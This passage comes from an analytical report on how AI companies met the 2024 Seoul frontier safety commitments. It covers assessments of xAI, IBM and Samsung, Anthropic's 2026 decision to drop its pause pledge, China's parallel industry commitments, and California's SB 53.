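METR recorded whether a provision existed, not how strong it was. xAI introduced its framework as an outline of thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that links reaching a threshold to a deployment decision, and considered the thresholds effectively non-binding.

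Some companies did more than the open clauses required. Anthropic promised to notify the US government about models that needed stronger security, and Google DeepMind said it would share information with appropriate authorities when a model reached a critical level, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* records. The Seoul text only recommends sharing such details "as appropriate". In May 2025 Anthropic also applied its third-level safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. The drafters hadn't specified what a company should do in that situation.

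The average framework was much weaker than it needed to be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that a company could score 54%, triple the median, by adopting the best practice among its peers on each criterion. Because companies were already using these practices, immature science can't explain the whole gap. A stricter text could have required some of them, though most may not have existed when the companies signed.

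### What IBM and Samsung published instead

IBM published its response, *Trustworthy AI at scale*, on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. It says that IBM's existing governance "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives", and describes the company's ethics principles, its system for tracking data and models, and a guide to its Granite models. The guide covers preparing data, training the model, evaluating it for vulnerabilities, and improving it with feedback. The rest of the response is largely a list of partnerships and open-source tools.

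These practices may well make IBM's products safer. But the company doesn't identify a severe risk, set a threshold for one or say what would make it stop developing a model, and those are the subjects of paragraphs II and IV.

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* describes in five pages how the company checks AI that runs on phones and other consumer devices. Samsung tests models for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and has a red team simulate attacks in an isolated environment. If testers find a problem, developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one before a second assessment. However, Samsung sets no threshold for severe risk and no condition for stopping.

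Samsung may not have had the Seoul commitments in mind. On its *AI Ethics* web page, updated in June 2026, the company writes that it joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge in May 2024 and fulfilled it partly by announcing this framework. Samsung signed both documents, but only the Seoul commitments called for a published safety framework. The company either confused the two or treated them as one.

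METR (2025) initially described the IBM and Samsung papers as "similar documents" to the other companies' policies. The later paper on emergency preparedness in China counted both companies among eight that had failed to honour their commitment. Both descriptions are defensible because the drafters never defined "safety framework". Each company has published a document about AI safety, but both documents lack most of what paragraphs I to IV call for.

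### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that had done most to establish the idea of stopping at a threshold. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause when safeguards weren't ready and adopted more flexible responses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review, and an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

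The main reason was competition. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

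Anthropic kept the Seoul promise to publicly explain any change of approach. It announced the new version on the day it took effect, published the full text and discussed its thinking in an accompanying post.

It is less clear whether the Seoul clause on evolving approaches covers this kind of change. The signatories justified the clause by "the evolving state of the science", and a rival's speed is not a scientific finding. But they promised only to give their reasons, and didn't say these had to be scientific. Science also played some part in the decision. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports Anthropic's assessment that the old policy had failed to create consensus about how much risk its models posed, and adds that this was especially true in biology. Without that consensus, it is hard to apply a rule that depends on whether a model has crossed a clear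 threshold.

Paragraph IV is a bigger problem for Anthropic, because it contains a promise to stop that makes no exception for what competitors are doing. Rewriting its own policy releases the company from that promise only if the broader reading of the clause is right and even the promise to stop may evolve.

A definite breach would require Anthropic to find that a model's risks exceeded a threshold and carry on anyway. None of these accounts of the revision reports such a case. The revision makes a breach harder to detect because Anthropic now relies more on its overall judgement of the risks and less on a fixed trigger. METR's policy director worried that giving up "binary thresholds" could allow risk to rise gradually without any single step setting off an alarm.

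The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally, and one reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing down together with other companies, but the institute notes that they haven't defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Anthropic still received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-. The latest list in METR's *Published company policies* includes four further versions of that framework.

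### Broken promises and permitted ones

These failures have different causes, and loose wording explains only some of them.

| What happened | Under the Seoul text |
|---|---|
| Six companies had no framework by December 2025 | A breach of the promise to publish by the Paris summit |
| IBM and Samsung published papers without thresholds for severe risks | Probably a breach of paragraph II, although "safety framework" is undefined |
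| Cohere focused on harms such as malware and discrimination | Permitted, because "severe risks" is undefined |
| Cohere set no conditions for halting | A shortfall against paragraph IV, which calls for explicit processes |
| Google DeepMind left unclear which body could halt deployment independently of executives | Permitted, because paragraph VI leaves the structure to the company |
| Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause | Disputed, depending on how much may "evolve" |

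The deadline was one of the clearest provisions in the commitments. Companies had to publish a document by a known event, and anyone could check online whether they had. Six still hadn't done so ten months later, including the late joiners MiniMax and 01.ai. More precise wording wouldn't have fixed this, because missing the deadline carried no formal penalty.

A company without a frontier model could argue that it had nothing to assess and therefore nothing to publish. IBM and Samsung didn't make this argument in their documents, and the British government didn't appear to expect it, since it announced that the companies "will each publish safety frameworks" where they hadn't already. Still, the argument is defensible, and the wording of the commitments leaves room for it.

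The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks companies' safety promises, reached a harsher verdict nine days after the summit opened. It found that most of the sixteen original signatories had missed at least one component of the promise. Its examples included Meta, which had published a framework, and Mistral, which had not. That standard is demanding, but it shows how much a simple count of published documents leaves out.

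### China's version of the promises

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, led the effort. Singer found similar and sometimes identical language in the Chinese and Seoul commitments, and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly.

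| Subject | What became of the Seoul provision |
|---|---|
| Testing before release and over a model's life | Kept, including red-teaming |
| Openness about capabilities and limitations | Kept in similar terms |
| Responsibility within the company | Kept, with dedicated safety and risk management teams |
| Research on risks, and using AI on global challenges | Kept |
| Security | Broadened to cover data and critical infrastructure |
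| Open-source models | Added, with a line on appropriate safety measures |
| Thresholds, and what to do on reaching them | Not a focus, and absent from AGORA's summary |

The largest difference is in the last row. Singer describes the Seoul commitments, in contrast to the Chinese text, as fundamentally about red lines and the steps a company takes when it reaches one. The short summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) covers teams, testing, data protection, infrastructure, transparency and research, but doesn't mention thresholds or a published safety framework.

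One Chinese company signed the original Seoul text, while seventeen signed a text that put much less emphasis on red lines. At first sight, many Chinese developers seem to have been unwilling to accept even thresholds they could set themselves. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive while the Chinese government was trying to promote AI for economic growth.

But more than the wording changed. Singer also points out that ideas about governance carry more weight in China if people can trace them to Chinese roots, and that the industry ministry's backing gave companies a strong reason to join. They might have signed a domestic text that included thresholds. Two months later, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the Seoul commitments, which do include thresholds, so the thresholds didn't deter every Chinese company.

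Some of the missing material came back in July 2025. An updated version of the Chinese commitments called for stronger assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed. That month the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, published a model framework that developers can choose to adopt. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

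Chinese companies have no better a record on disclosure than the Seoul signatories. The paper on emergency preparedness cites a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking skills but kept the results private.

### Binding rules or a common format

Critics argued from the start that no wording could make up for the lack of enforcement. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, written soon after the summit, the American non-profit Center for AI Safety accepted that scaling policies were useful as one layer of defence. But it warned that companies could violate the commitments "without serious repercussions", and that the pursuit of profit could erode even sincere promises. Anthropic cited competition when explaining its 2026 revision, which gives this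 argument some support.

A reader replied under the newsletter that a company that breaks a voluntary promise looks untrustworthy to regulators and its own staff, and may face claims of deceptive advertising or of misleading shareholders. The reader added that new teams and procedures become hard to dismantle, and thought campaigners would discourage companies by dismissing each promise as soon as they had obtained it.

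The strength of that reply depends on the wording, because most of these consequences follow only if outsiders can show that a company broke its word. They can easily show that it missed a deadline, but much less easily that it failed to act "as appropriate" or provide "sufficient resources". The open clauses therefore make a broken promise harder to identify and less damaging to the company.

Supporters of the commitments mostly valued them as a common format. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI expected them to speed up shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. This has partly happened. METR can compare twelve frameworks under the same nine headings, and other researchers can score them against one set of criteria. But those researchers found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them.

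Yi Zeng, who also endorsed the commitments, wanted thresholds to be "interoperable", so that one company's limits would mean something to the others. The text gives companies a shared list of topics but no shared scale for risk. Meta and Microsoft both describe a critical level of risk, but the two levels may not represent the same danger.

California has since made much of the format compulsory. Under Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, large developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it, with penalties of up to a million dollars. New York has passed a similar law. The California law makes the promises enforceable but not much more specific, because it refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and so lets each company choose its own limits, as the Seoul commitments did. Supporters of the common format can fairly claim that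 published frameworks helped lead to these laws, although the companies' earlier policies may deserve more credit than the Seoul text.
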